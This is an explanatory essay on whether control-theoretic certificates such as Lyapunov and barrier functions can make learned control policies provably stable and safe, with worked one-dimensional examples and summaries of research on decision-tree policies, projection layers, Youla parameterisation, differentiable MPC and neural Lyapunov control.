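# Whether control theory can make learned policies verifiable enough to trust

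## Learned controllers and what a control-theoretic guarantee says

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and acting on the measurements. A thermostat that switches a heater and an autopilot that holds an aircraft level are both controllers. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote controllers by hand as equations, but many newer ones are trained. A neural network takes in the measurements and returns an action, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good behaviour) adjusts the network until the reward is high.

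Learned controllers do well on hard problems in robotics, but nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in a situation that testing didn't cover. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, describes the drawbacks as lost transparency and missing guarantees. It argues that a mathematical proof, learned alongside the controller, makes the approach "trustable". Whether it does depends on what the proof establishes and what it applies to.

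### The parts of the problem

Reinforcement learning and control theory start from the same objects (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). The state is the list of numbers that, together with the action, determines what happens next. The dynamics model is the set of equations assumed to describe how the state changes under each action. A policy, also called a controller in physical systems, is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The closed loop is the system and its policy together, each affecting the other.

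The smallest useful example has one number as its state. Let x be an error, the distance between where something is and where it should be, and let the error one step later be

x' = 2x + u,

where u is the action. Without control (u = 0) the error doubles at each step, so an error of 1 becomes 1,024 after ten steps. Now take the policy u = −1.5x, which pushes back in proportion to the error. Substituting it gives x' = 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, and the error halves at each step instead.

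The point x = 0 is an equilibrium, a state where the closed loop remains if it starts there. It was also an equilibrium without control, but an unstable one, so any disturbance would drive the state away from it. Stabilizing it requires feedback. If the actions were fixed in advance, a mistake of 0.001 in estimating the initial error would double at every step and exceed 1 after ten steps.

### Why a good average is not a guarantee

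Reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers judge policies by different criteria. Vernade and colleagues illustrate this with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In reinforcement learning, the policy earns reward for the distance the robot covers, however it runs, while a control engineer would traditionally ask whether the joints follow their intended paths. Training aims to increase the expected sum of rewards, which is an average over starting states and any randomness in the system or the policy, so a rare disaster barely changes it.

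In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) measured how much can be missed by looking only at an average. Their benchmark was CartPole, in which a simulated cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. A run fails when the pole leans by more than about 12 degrees or the cart leaves its allowed section of track. The policy earns a point for every step before failure, up to 500, so the reward matches the safety requirement completely.

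König and colleagues picked six policies that averaged at least 490 points over 30 runs, all built from decision trees (nested yes-or-no tests on the state). They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a condition holds at every state in a region, or to find a state where it fails. The verifier checked whether the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track for 200 steps from every permitted start. No policy passed, and for one of them the verifier could prove the condition for only 27 steps.

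A policy may work even when its proof fails, because this verifier uses slightly enlarged sets of states and sometimes ran out of memory. But for two of the six policies, König and colleagues found actual runs that fail before step 200. One of the two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 runs has about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

The failure rate of about one in eight million starts holds only for starts drawn at random the way the test drew them. The simulation is deterministic, so a cart that began every run from one of the twelve bad states would fail every time. More testing makes an unexpected failure less likely but can't rule one out, because the possible starts form a continuum and any test samples finitely many of them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*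 that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot supply.

### Lyapunov functions and the region they cover

Control theorists get such guarantees from a certificate, which is a function of the system's state. If the function has certain properties at every state in a region, they imply a guarantee about the system's behaviour. The best-known kind is named after Aleksandr Lyapunov and is more than a century old.

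In the example, we can take V(x) = x², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. One step of the closed loop turns it into (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, whatever the state. After ten steps it is below a millionth of its starting value. Since V is zero only at the target, the error must approach zero.

A function of this sort is a Lyapunov function. Writing g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop, and placing the target at zero, Li and colleagues require

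V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0.

In the example κ is 0.75. The usual intuition is that a system that keeps losing energy comes to rest. Checking the conditions does not require simulating a trajectory, because the last inequality compares each state only with its immediate successor. If that inequality holds everywhere, applying it t times gives V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x_0), which bounds V at every future step. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the benefit of a certificate as replacing a condition on all possible trajectories with a condition on single points. It adds that the word "certificate" does not imply that the checking takes little computation.

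The calculation carries over to any linear system. Vernade and colleagues write the dynamics as x' = Ax + Bu and the policy as u = Kx, where x and u are now lists of numbers and A, B and K are matrices. With V(x) = xᵀPx, for a matrix P that makes V positive away from zero, the requirement that V never rises becomes

(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P ⪯ 0,

where the symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left never yields a positive value of xᵀMx. Convergence needs the strict version. Setting A = 2, B = 1, K = −1.5 and P = 1 gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, as before. Nonlinear systems have no general recipe for V, which is why researchers now train neural networks to serve as one.

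So far the guarantee covers errors of any size because we have put no limit on the force the policy can apply, but real motors have limits. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1, so the policy applies −1.5x when that is within the limits and full corrective force otherwise. Small errors still halve. From x = 0.9, full force reduces the error to 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, then to 0.6, after which it halves at each step. From x = 1, the error stays at 1. From x = 1.1, it grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and on without bound.

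The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target, {x_0 : x_t → 0 as t → ∞}. Here it is the interval between −1 and 1, excluding the end points. A proof often covers only part of this region. V = x² falls everywhere inside the interval, but ever more slowly towards the ends. With κ = 0.2, the inequality holds at 0.9 and fails at 0.95. A certificate with that κ could therefore cover errors up to 0.9 and leave out some larger errors from which the system also recovers.

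The certified interval is also an invariant set, a set S that the closed loop never leaves once inside, so if x is in S, then g(x) is in S. Here the interval is invariant because V falls, and leaving would require V to rise. The proof also needs invariance, because checking the inequality inside a region proves little if trajectories can leave for states where nobody checked it. Li and colleagues' theorem therefore requires an invariant set on which V falls.

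### Settling and staying out of danger

Stability means that the system settles at its target. (Textbooks call this asymptotic stability and use "stability" alone for the weaker property of staying close to the target.) Safety means that the system never enters a set of forbidden states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. In his sense, safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually do, so settling at a target is a case of liveness. For example, an oven controller is safe if the temperature always stays below 400°F and stable if it settles at the desired 200°F (*Survey on safe robot control via learning*, 2025).

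A system can have either property without the other. In one example, the action is again unlimited, there is a wall at x = −2, and the system starts at x = 3.

| Policy | Closed loop | First errors | Settles at 0? | Stays clear of the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1.5x | x' = 0.5x | 3, 1.5, 0.75 | yes | yes |
| u = −2.9x | x' = −0.9x | 3, −2.7, 2.43 | yes | no |
| u = −x | x' = x | 3, 3, 3 | no | yes |
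| u = −3x | x' = −x | 3, −3, 3 | no | no |

The policy u = −2.9x has a valid Lyapunov function, x², which falls to 81 per cent of its value at each step, but the policy still drives the system through the wall on the first move. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the same pattern for systems that have only stability: a trajectory starts inside the safe region, leaves it, and converges afterwards. Under u = −x, by contrast, the system never hits anything but also never converges to the origin.

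The certificate for safety is a barrier function, which marks out a set of safe states that the system can be kept from leaving. It is a function h that is zero or positive on that set and negative outside it. For a fixed closed loop the condition in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) amounts to

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ above 0 and at most 1.

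If h is at least zero now, the right-hand side is at least zero, so h remains at least zero at every later step. Its value can shrink by at most the fraction γ per step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a smaller γ keeps the system further from the edge.

One candidate for the wall is h(x) = x + 2. Under u = −1.5x, the next value of h is 0.5x + 2, which is always more than half of h(x), so the condition holds with γ = 0.5. Under u = −2.9x, the first step from x = 3 takes h from 5 to −0.7, so the condition fails.

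A Lyapunov function can also show that a system stays within its permitted states, if one of the invariant sets it defines fits inside them. Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive because it makes every smaller level set invariant as well. A barrier function lets the system move freely inside the safe set and does not require it to come to rest.

The choice of h must account for the motor's limit as well as the wall. With the limit restored, a system at x = −1.5 has not yet reached the wall. But even with the strongest push to the right, it moves to −3 + 1 = −2, at the wall, and then to −3, beyond it. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from a set in which the closed loop can remain forever. The state −1.5 is safe only in the first sense. With the limited motor, h(x) = x + 2 is therefore no longer a barrier function, but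 h(x) = x + 1 is, since full force to the right can keep the system from crossing −1 if it starts at or to the right of that point. Wang and colleagues find the same effect for a simulated car on a race track, which must keep further from the edge the faster it goes so that it has room to stop or turn.

A barrier function can also serve while the system runs, inside a safety filter that replaces a policy's unsafe actions.

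### The argument for trust, in four premises

The argument that certificates make learned controllers trustworthy has four premises. Together they imply that the machine does what people need it to do from every starting state in the certified region, but this conclusion does not follow if any premise is missing.

1. The policy, or a certificate for it, has a form that mathematics can analyse. In the example both are one-line formulas, and substitution does the rest. König and colleagues worked with decision trees for this reason: a tree cuts the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each, so a program can follow whole boxes of states at once.

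2. The certificate's conditions are proved at every state of a region. For V(x) = x² with an unlimited motor, a line of algebra does this for all x. When V and the policy are neural networks, the proof must still rule out an exception anywhere among infinitely many states, and a million successful spot checks do not amount to one.

3. The real system behaves as the dynamics model says, and it starts in that region. König and colleagues state that a proof refers to a policy and a model of the environment. If the real system multiplied its error by 2.6 where the model has 2, the policy u = −1.5x would give x' = 1.1x. The error would grow, and every line of the proof about x' = 2x + u would remain correct. With the limited motor, a start at 1.1 defeats the guarantee even when the model is exact.

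4. The proved property is the one people care about. Somebody has to write the specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. In Wang and colleagues' account the designer encodes requirements such as avoiding collisions, keeping to a lane or respecting a speed limit as a set of permitted states. A proof that x never falls below −2 concerns the number −2. That the wall stands there, and that hitting it is the harm to prevent, are things the designer has to get right.

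## Building control structure into a policy

The argument for trusting a learned policy starts with a policy that can be analysed mathematically. Engineers can ensure this before training by choosing a design in which every policy that training could produce has some useful property. People can often understand such designs too, but being able to understand a policy is no guarantee that its behaviour can be proved, or the reverse.

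### Readable policies and provable policies

A policy is readable if a person can follow how it gets from an observation to an action. It is provable for a given property if someone can show that the closed loop has that property throughout a region of states. Readability depends on the policy alone, while provability also depends on the dynamics model.

A PID law, a standard controller in industry, is about as readable as a policy can be. It adds up a proportional, an integral and a derivative term, which are multiples of the current error x, of the sum s of all errors so far, and of the latest change Δ in the error. For the system of the previous section, x' = 2x + u, consider

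u = −(1.5x + 0.5s + Δ).

Anyone can work this out by hand. From an error of 1, with Δ = 0 at the first step, the errors run 1, 0, 0.5, −1, 0.75, −2, 2.1, −3.8, then grow in magnitude by about 48 per cent per step. If the law leaves out Δ, the errors die away. The instability comes from the formula and the system together, so nobody could see it from the formula alone.

Now let a neural network N with a million weights adjust the simple policy u = −1.5x:

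u = −1.5x + 0.4x·tanh(N(x)).

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, so the size of the adjustment never exceeds 0.4|x|. The closed loop then multiplies the error by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9 at each step, and the system settles whatever the weights are. The proof uses only the limit on the size of the network's contribution, so it holds even though nobody can interpret the weights.

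### Decision trees as policies

Decision trees seemed to offer both properties. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a network and then fits a tree to the network's choices. The fitting gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward, so more of the tree's branches deal with those states. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

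In Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, the network and the tree extracted from it both scored the maximum of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so neither policy was trained to bring it to rest. To get a stable tree, they trained a new one to copy a linear-quadratic regulator instead of the network. This is a classical controller that engineers compute from the dynamics model by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. The new tree had one test and two leaves, with a linear formula at each leaf.

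Bastani and colleagues found a Lyapunov function for this tree in 3.9 seconds. It certifies a region that includes every state whose four components are all at most 0.03 in absolute value. The proof applies to a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole equations and considers only the leaf that handles the upright position, where the tree is a linear controller. The general argument also has a gap. It takes the certified region to be the overlap between the linear controller's region of attraction and the states that the tree assigns to that leaf. This overlap would also have to be invariant, because a trajectory that crosses into the other leaf comes under a different formula.

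They proved a separate safety property, that the pole stays up while the cart moves right, but only for the first ten steps and for linearised equations. The closest follow-up work on proof is the study by König and colleagues described in the previous section, and none of its trees passed.

Readability helped in one of the VIPER experiments. In a simplified Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The researchers found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added one node by hand. The verifier then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network had not failed from that start, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Because a tree can behave differently from the network it came from, a proof about the tree does not apply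 to the network.

Decision trees stop being readable as they grow. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree nearly matched the network's reward (4,014 against 4,189) but had 9,757 nodes. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, kept trees small by training them directly instead of copying a network. Each internal node tests one measurement against a threshold, and each leaf holds a linear formula that uses only a few measurements. Gradient-based training normally needs soft tests that blend both branches, and when earlier researchers hardened the tests after training, they got a different and often worse policy. Paleja and colleagues kept the tests hard during training and still passed gradients through the tree.

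Paleja and colleagues' trees matched or beat the alternatives in six simulated tasks, by up to 33 per cent in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. In a study with 34 people, participants rated the trees easier to simulate by hand and quicker to validate than neural networks. Paleja and colleagues also argue that a program can verify such a tree in linear time. This verification covers the actions a tree outputs for a given set of inputs. Proving that a car stays in its lane also requires a model of the car's dynamics.

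Later work has mostly tried to make the trees easier to read. *SPOT* (2025) argues that a person can follow a tree by hand only if its depth or number of leaves is limited, and adds that finding the best tree under such a limit is notoriously difficult. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) observes that trees extracted from networks are explicit but often too large for people to understand reliably, and studies how to prune them. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) gives up some optimality to get trees that are easier to explain. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses trees for policies that permit several actions in the same state. A smaller tree also gives a verifier fewer cases to check, but it does not by itself show that the closed loop is stable.

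### A linear controller plus a bounded correction

The network with the tanh was an instance of the simplest construction that builds in a guarantee. An engineer designs a stabilising linear controller, and training adds a correction w(x) of limited size. With u = −1.5x + w(x), the example becomes

x' = 0.5x + w(x), with |w(x)| ≤ L|x|.

The size of the next error is then at most 0.5|x| + L|x|, so after t steps |x_t| ≤ (0.5 + L)^t |x_0|. If L is below 0.5, the error shrinks to zero, and V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for every correction that obeys the limit, with κ = 1 − (0.5 + L)². At L = 0.5 the guarantee fails, because the correction w(x) = 0.5x gives x' = x and the error never changes. At L = 0.6, the design allows the correction w(x) = 0.6x, which makes the error grow by a tenth per step, though training might never produce it.

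The limit on the correction w(x) has to shrink along with the error. If the limit is only a constant, |w(x)| ≤ c, the error may not vanish, and the proof shows only that it ends up within 2c of zero. For example, a constant correction of 0.1 would leave the system at rest with an error of 0.2.

This argument generalizes to the small-gain theorem. The gain of a system is, roughly, the largest factor by which it amplifies a signal. Two stable systems connected in a loop stay stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Here the base loop x' = 0.5x + w has gain 2, since a constant input w eventually produces an error of 2w. The correction has gain L, so the loop is stable if 2L < 1, which is the same condition as before, L < 0.5.

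The engineer must know a stabilising controller in advance, and how wrong the dynamics model could be. Suppose the factor 2 in x' = 2x + u could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. The linear controller then multiplies the error by up to 0.6, so L must stay below 0.4. Motor limits also shrink the region where the proof holds. If u must lie between −1 and 1, a policy with L just below 0.4 can output an action of nearly 1.9|x|, so the proof covers only errors up to about 0.52.

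However, the bound excludes many good corrections. Any correction w(x) = cx with c between −1.5 and 0.5 gives a stable loop, but the small-gain condition allows only values of c between −0.5 and 0.5. It excludes half the stable range because it limits a correction's size regardless of its direction. The excluded half starts at w(x) = −0.5x, which would remove the whole error in one step.

In robotics this architecture is known as residual reinforcement learning. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *React to Surprises* that a small-gain proof of its stability is possible but generally conservative, and that people who train residual policies usually do not enforce stability at all. A stabilising base controller does not guarantee stability by itself, because the learned part may be strong enough to destabilise the system.

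### Projecting actions onto a stabilising set

A less wasteful approach checks each action individually. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020), a network can propose any action, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action that makes a Lyapunov function fall fast enough.

In the running example, add a disturbance d that may be as large as a tenth of the error:

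x' = 2x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1|x|.

Suppose the error must shrink by at least a tenth per step, even under the worst disturbance. This requires |2x + u| ≤ 0.8|x|. At x = 1, the permitted actions range from −2.8 to −1.2. If the network outputs −1, the layer changes it to −1.2. If the network outputs −2, which cancels the predicted error completely, the layer leaves it unchanged. The small-gain condition would have ruled out −2.

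Donti and colleagues work in continuous time with several state variables. Their model is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gd, with ‖d‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where the matrices are known. The unknown d stands for outside disturbances and for errors in the model. Before any training, a standard optimisation program computes a linear controller K together with a matrix P, such that V(x) = xᵀPx falls at the required rate under u = Kx whatever the disturbance. The permitted set at state x then consists of all actions for which

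dV/dt ≤ −αV

under the worst permitted disturbance, where α sets the speed of convergence. The set is never empty, because Kx always belongs to it.

When D = 0, so that the size of the disturbance does not depend on the action, the condition becomes a single linear inequality ηᵀu ≤ ζ. Both η and ζ depend on the current state, and ζ gets smaller as the possible disturbance grows. The nearest permitted action to a proposal û is

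u = û − max(0, (ηᵀû − ζ)/(ηᵀη)) η.

The formula leaves the proposal unchanged if it meets the inequality and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the boundary. Gradients can pass through the formula, so the network trains with the layer in place. The policy satisfies the stability condition throughout training, including before the first update.

Donti and colleagues tested the method in simulation on five systems, first under ordinary conditions and then with a disturbance chosen to do as much damage as the bounds allow. The table gives the loss (lower is better) for three controllers: a network trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm; the same kind of network with the projection layer; and the linear controller on which the projection is based.

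| System | Network alone: ordinary / worst case | Projected network: ordinary / worst case | Linear controller: ordinary / worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 | 253 / 1,009 |
| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 80 / 1,669 | 199 / 1,900 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 10.2 / 42.2 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 13.8 / 64.8 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.73 / 0.99 |

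Under ordinary conditions, the projected network performed only slightly worse than the PPO network without the projection, and it beat the linear controller in every case. The projection hurt performance more in networks trained by a planner that knew the exact dynamics. On the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, such a network had a loss of 2.5 without the projection and 11.0 with it.

In the worst-case results, the projected network stayed stable on all five systems, as the theory requires, but on the microgrid (a small local electricity network) its loss was nine times that of the linear controller. The stability condition sets a minimum rate at which V must fall but does not limit the loss, which also includes control effort.

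The method needs the full state at every moment, valid bounds on the model's error, and a quadratic Lyapunov function V that works across the region. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the bounds hold only in a box around the target. Donti and colleagues therefore start each run from a smaller box, inside a level set of V that fits within the larger box, so that the system cannot leave the region where the bounds apply. In defining the set of permitted actions, they also assume that the actuators can deliver any action. With a weak motor, there may be no action that is both stabilising and possible at states far from the target.

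*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) projects the network's parameters instead of its actions. After each training step, an optimisation program replaces the controller with a nearby one that provably stabilises the system with a chosen margin for error. The projection takes a lot of computation, so the program first checks whether the controller can be certified without changes. A later section covers similar layers that can enforce a barrier function's condition instead of a Lyapunov function's.

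### The Youla parameterisation: reacting only to surprises

In both constructions so far, the learned part reacts to the state, and its actions then change that state. This feedback loop is why the learned part must be constrained. The Youla parameterisation, which Youla and Kučera developed for linear systems in the 1970s, removes the loop by letting the learned part react only to the dynamics model's prediction errors.

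Take x' = 2x + u + d again, with an outside disturbance d of any size. At each step the controller uses its model to predict the next error, 2x + u, and compares the prediction with what happens. If the model is exact, the difference is d. A learned component Q turns these surprises into an extra action v, which the controller adds to −1.5x:

x' = 0.5x + v + d.

The surprises do not depend on v, so Q is not part of a feedback loop. Suppose v is q times the latest surprise, and a single disturbance of size 1 hits a system at rest. The error becomes 1, then 0.5 + q, and halves at every step after that. The system settles for every value of q because of its structure, but training has to find a value that performs well. With q = −0.5, the error is zero at the second step, while with q = 100 it jumps to 100.5 before it decays.

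Q can be far more complicated than a multiplication, as long as it is itself stable. Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network with internal memory, built so that any parameter values give a stable system. Ordinary gradient training can then change the parameters freely without producing an unstable controller. When sensors do not measure the whole state, the design also needs an observer, a program that estimates the state from the measurements and makes the predictions.

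The kind of stability they prove is called contraction. If two runs receive the same inputs but start from different states, the distance between them shrinks exponentially:

|x_t − y_t| ≤ βα^t |x_0 − y_0|, with α below 1.

They prefer this to convergence to one known target because a robot has to behave well across many operating conditions, including some absent from its training data. For linear systems, and for nonlinear systems whose full state is measured exactly, they prove that every suitable Q gives a contracting closed loop that responds smoothly to its inputs, and that every controller with such a closed loop corresponds to some suitable Q. In these cases the structure does not limit achievable performance, because it excludes no controller with the desired property.

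The result weakens for nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements. Barbara and colleagues give a counterexample with one state variable,

x' = 0.5|x| + u − r + d,

where r is a known reference signal. The base controller does nothing, the observer runs a copy of the model without d, and Q is a simple function with a steep slope. Each part is stable. Yet under a constant disturbance of 2, runs from different starts follow different trajectories forever. The absolute value makes the surprises depend on the actions, which brings back the loop. The trajectories do remain bounded, and Barbara and colleagues prove in general that they stay within a tube around the undisturbed path, whose width is proportional to the disturbance.

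An inaccurate model also restores the loop. Suppose the real system multiplies its error by 2.1 where the model has 2. Each surprise now contains a tenth of the previous error, and the closed loop without outside disturbances becomes

x_{t+1} = 0.6x_t + 0.1q·x_{t−1}.

With q = 5, which was harmless when the model was exact, the errors now grow by about 7 per cent per step in the long run. With q = −0.5 the system still settles, so a gentle Q can tolerate a model error that destabilises the system under an aggressive Q.

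Barbara and colleagues faced this problem in a simulated, linearised cart-pole whose pole could have any mass from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. They went back to a small-gain condition and limited the gain of Q. The extra action affected the surprises much less than it affected the raw measurements, so Q was allowed a gain of up to 1.7, while a residual policy with the same kind of network was limited to 0.15 (each behind its own frequency filter). The residual policy performed far worse than the Youla policy, which stabilised the cart-pole over the whole range of masses and performed about as well as a classical controller of fixed form that knows the mass.

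They also trained a residual policy with no stability constraint, using a standard recurrent network. It did well at most pole masses but went unstable with the lightest poles. In runs as long as those used in training, it looked almost the same as the stable policy, and it diverged only later. A related experiment used a linear system whose best controller is close to unstable. Residual policies for that system appeared to work over the 100 seconds used in training but failed in longer runs.

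The method requires a stabilising base controller and a good observer in advance, and therefore a good model. These requirements may explain its limited use. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) reports that nonlinear versions of Youla's method have never been widely used in real-world control, although neural networks have made them easier to optimise. Barbara and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation.

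### Optimisation inside the policy

Model predictive control (MPC) replans at every step. The controller uses the dynamics model to find the sequence of actions from the current state that minimises a cost over the next few steps, subject to limits such as maximum thrust. It applies the first action, measures the new state and repeats. The cost is usually a weighted sum of quantities that engineers recognise, such as distance from a path or use of the brakes.

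Amos and colleagues made such a planner trainable in 2018. The best plan z satisfies a set of optimality equations F(z, θ) = 0, where θ contains the cost weights. Differentiating these equations shows how the plan changes when the weights change:

dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

A training algorithm can therefore adjust the weights by gradient descent, as if the planner were one more layer of a network. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) write in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* that the 2018 work recovered the settings of an existing controller by imitating it, on small problems such as cart-pole. They combined the planner with reinforcement learning to race drones. A neural network takes observations of the drone and the next gates and outputs the cost weights, which the planner uses to compute thrust commands.

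The simulation tests added a gust of wind that was not in any policy's training. The combined policy finished 83 per cent of runs, a plain network 6.5 per cent and a conventional MPC controller none. On a real track the advantage almost disappeared. The combined policy succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs and the plain network in 85.7 per cent, with nearly equal lap times of about 5.4 seconds. The combined policy also took 13.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.5 for the plain network, and eleven and a half hours to train, compared with 21 minutes.

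The planner is designed so that its commands always respect the drone's input limits. The method does not support limits on the state, so the optimisation problem has no constraint to prevent collisions.

Readable weights do not fill this gap, and they do not even imply stability. Take x' = 2x + u once more, and let the planner look one step ahead, with weight 1 on the squared error and weight 2 on the squared effort. It minimises

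(2x + u)² + 2u².

The best action is u = −(2/3)x, which gives x' = (4/3)x, so the error grows by a third at every step. The weights are readable, the model is exact and the program finds the true optimum each time. The planner still diverges because its cost ignores everything beyond the next step, including the extra effort needed later when it saves effort now. With the same weights and a two-step horizon, the closed loop multiplies the error by about 0.71 at each step, and the system settles. Stability depends on the weights, the horizon and the dynamics together, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

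In the learned versions, the weights also change from moment to moment. In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026) trained a racing controller in which a network with 81,681 parameters turns 44 measurements into 17 cost weights. A person can read the 17 weights at any state, but the network that produces them is as opaque as any other.

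Zhang and colleagues extended this controller, trained it in simulation with random puddles and random tyre grip, and tested it on a full-size car, a Lexus LC 500. The test track was an oval with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The controller completed all four trials, including 12 passes through a puddle. An MPC controller with fixed, hand-tuned weights spun out in all four of its trials. The car's largest sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it travels) was at most 4.2 degrees with the learned weights and at least 35 degrees with the fixed ones.

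The learned weights on sideslip and on the car's rate of turn were readable and, on average, about 100 times the hand-tuned ones, which explains why the car avoided sliding. But explaining four successful trials does not rule out failure in a fifth. The planner's model also used normal grip throughout, so it was wrong in the puddles, and a proof about that model would not have covered the conditions the experiment tested.

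Constraints in these methods are often weaker than they look. There may be no plan that satisfies every limit, and training would then stop, so Zhang and colleagues allow violations during training and penalise them. Differentiable predictive control, a related method, trains a network offline by simulating the closed loop, which avoids planning at run time. *SD-DPC* (2026) describes the constraints in this method as enforced only through penalties. Penalties discourage violations, but a policy that minimises average loss may still violate some constraints.

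Researchers have several ways to recover a guarantee. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) cites work that adds tube-based MPC, in which the planner keeps a margin around its path wide enough to absorb every permitted disturbance. Its own theorems show that training converges, though to a suboptimal controller if the model stays imperfect. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) lists other options, such as keeping the planner at run time or adding a projection layer or a fallback policy. Its own method derives the set of feasible actions and designs the network so its outputs always lie in that set.

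The classical remedy for a short horizon is to make the cost of the final planned state account for everything that comes after it. In the one-step example, raising the weight on the final error from 1 to 11/3 makes the planner behave exactly like the two-step planner. An engineer who wants a proof chooses a Lyapunov function as this final cost, which guarantees that each new plan has a lower cost than the last. For linear systems, solving a standard equation gives such a function. For nonlinear systems, somebody has to find one, just as somebody has to find the Lyapunov function that a projection layer needs.

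## Lyapunov functions: proving that a system settles

Researchers who train a neural network as a Lyapunov function usually train the policy at the same time, because a policy that performs well may still have no Lyapunov function that anyone can find. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the policy and the function together satisfy the Lyapunov conditions.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

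The procedure predates its use with neural networks. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, used it to search for polynomial Lyapunov functions. A learner proposed a candidate, a verifier looked for a state where it failed, and a model predictive controller demonstrated what to do from that state. Each failure ruled out a set of candidates. The function that passed verification gave a controller with a guarantee, and this controller needed less computation than the model predictive controller.

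In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao presented *Neural Lyapunov Control*, the origin of most current methods. They work in continuous time, where V must have a negative rate of change at every state. If the closed loop moves according to dx/dt = f(x), this rate is

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x),

where ∇V lists the slopes of V along each state variable. Training minimises the average, over sampled states, of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)².

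A negative V, a rising V and a V that is not zero at the target each add to this loss.

The example from the earlier sections, x' = 2x + u, shows how such a loss corrects a policy. Take V(x) = x² and u = −kx, and start from k = 0.9. Each step multiplies the error by 1.1, so V rises by 0.21x². A larger k reduces the rise, so gradient descent increases k. At k = 1 the loss reaches zero and training can stop, but the closed loop is then x' = x and the error never shrinks. The usual remedy is to add a margin δ, so that the loss penalises any step in which V falls by less than δ.

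Zero loss at sampled states does not prove that the conditions hold at every state, so Chang and colleagues pass V and the policy to dReal, a solver for equations and inequalities over the real numbers. dReal searches a whole region, except for a tiny ball around the target, for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. If it finds one, they add the state to the training set and resume training. If it reports that there is none, the conditions hold throughout the region outside the ball. Because dReal allows a small numerical error, it may report a false counterexample, which leads to some extra training, but its report that no counterexample exists is reliable.

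Chang and colleagues initialise the policy as a linear-quadratic regulator, because training from random values rarely finds a good one. The Lyapunov function V can start from random weights. Their policies were almost always linear in practice, so the neural network's main contribution was the certificate.

For an inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues trained for 26 seconds and proved that the conditions hold at all states within a distance of 6 from the target. The linear-quadratic regulator gave an ellipse 6 long and 0.1 wide. A polynomial method gave one 1.75 by 1.2, but simulated trajectories escaped from it. A balancing robot with two links took 6,000 seconds of training. For this robot and a model of a hovering aircraft, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

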